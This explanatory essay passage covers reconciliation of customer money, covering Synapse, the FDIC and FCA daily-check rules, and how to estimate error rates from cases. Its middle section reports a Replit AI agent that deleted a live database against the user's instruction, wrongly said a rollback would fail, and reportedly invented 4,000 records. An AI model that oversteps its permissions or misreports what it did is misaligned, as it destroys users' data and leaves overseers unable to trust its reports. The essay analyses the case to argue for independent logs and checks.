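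Deposit insurance didn't help, because it covers customers when a bank fails, and none of the banks had failed. In an August 2025 complaint, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau alleged that Synapse had not kept adequate records of where customers' money was or made sure its records matched the banks' records.

The bank balances were reliable but covered only totals, while the ledger, which covered individual customers, was unreliable. Ana could not answer the question that mattered to her from either. Reconciliation might have repaired the ledger, but it happened only after the collapse of the company that understood the ledger.

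In September 2024 the FDIC proposed a rule for banks that hold pooled accounts of this kind, which was still a proposal a year later. Each bank would have to record who owns the money and how much each person has, and reconcile those records with the account at the end of every business day. It could leave the record-keeping to another company, but only if it had direct and continuous access to the records.

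A daily check would have exposed a gap while it was small and people could still remember the transactions behind it. Access to the ledger would also have let the banks keep paying customers. The check only works if each bank compares the ledger with the cash in its own account, because a downloaded copy of the ledger would always match the original.

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates payment companies, looked at firms that became insolvent between early 2018 and mid-2023. On average, these firms had protected 65% less money than they owed their customers. In August 2025 the FCA adopted rules, effective from 7 May 2026, that require payment firms to reconcile customers' money at least once each business day, both within their own records and against outside records such as bank statements. Firms must also report to the FCA every month, and most need an annual audit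 of how they protect the money.

Internal reconciliation can reveal that a firm has set aside too little to cover the amounts in its customer ledger. External reconciliation can reveal that the bank doesn't have the money the firm thinks it set aside. Neither will detect that somebody has swapped two customers' balances, because every total stays the same, but the customers might notice if they look at their own balances.

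### An agent that misreported a database

No official inquiry has yet produced an account of an AI agent's false report comparable to the Horizon judgments. The evidence for a well-known case from July 2025 comes from the customer's posts and the company's response.

Jason Lemkin, an investor who runs a community for software companies, was building an application with an AI agent from Replit, whose software writes and runs programs on request. He had told the agent not to make changes without permission, but it deleted the application's live database, which contained records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies.

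Lemkin asked whether he could restore the data. The agent replied that a rollback, which returns a database to an earlier state, wouldn't work. Lemkin tried it anyway and recovered the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. He said the company would separate the databases agents use for development from live ones, and add a mode in which the agent can plan and discuss without changing anything.

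Lemkin could easily test the agent's claim that a rollback was impossible, and he did so by attempting one. A user who trusted the claim might have rebuilt the database by hand or given up on it. As in the experiments on agents' reports, the agent's confident statement was weak evidence of the system's actual state.

Lemkin also said that the agent had filled a database with 4,000 invented people. If so, checking a claim about one of them against that database would have returned "supported", because the agent had written both the claim and the record. A log outside the agent's control could have shown that the agent created the entries. Replit's separation of databases limits the damage an agent can do but doesn't make its reports more accurate.

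The public evidence doesn't establish why the agent gave the wrong answer about the rollback. It may have had no information about Replit's backup system and produced a plausible reply, or it may have misread information it had. A full log of its tool calls would help distinguish these explanations, and would be more informative than asking the agent to explain its answer.

### From a case to a rate

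One well-documented case is enough to refute the claim that something can't happen. The Dalmellington case proved that Horizon could create a shortfall by itself, however many other branches had correct accounts. Investigators can also trace an error through a case in more detail than most experiments allow, because they can question witnesses and demand internal documents.

These cases can't show how often similar failures happen, because nobody holds an inquiry when a bank confirmation is genuine or a clerk quickly resolves a discrepancy. Many failures also stay hidden. A subpostmaster who quietly paid a £50 shortfall had little reason to go to court, and would be missing from any count of convictions. Even the FCA's average shortfall of 65% covers only firms that became insolvent, so it is a poor guide to the typical payment company.

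It is hard to tell from a single case what would have prevented the failure. Direct contact with the banks exposed Wirecard's false balances in 2020, so the same step would probably have worked earlier. It is less clear that better accounts would have helped at Thorp, where staff already had good evidence of a leak.

Investigators can use a known case to search for others like it. After the Dalmellington fault, Fujitsu searched its records for the same pattern and found 112 possible occurrences over five years, most of which somebody had corrected at the time. If the shop finds that its agent has reported a refund that the bank rejected, it can search a year of messages for similar cases and divide the count by the number of refunds to get a rate for that kind of error. To estimate the errors that nobody has thought to search for, it still needs a person to check a random sample of messages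 against the bank's own records.
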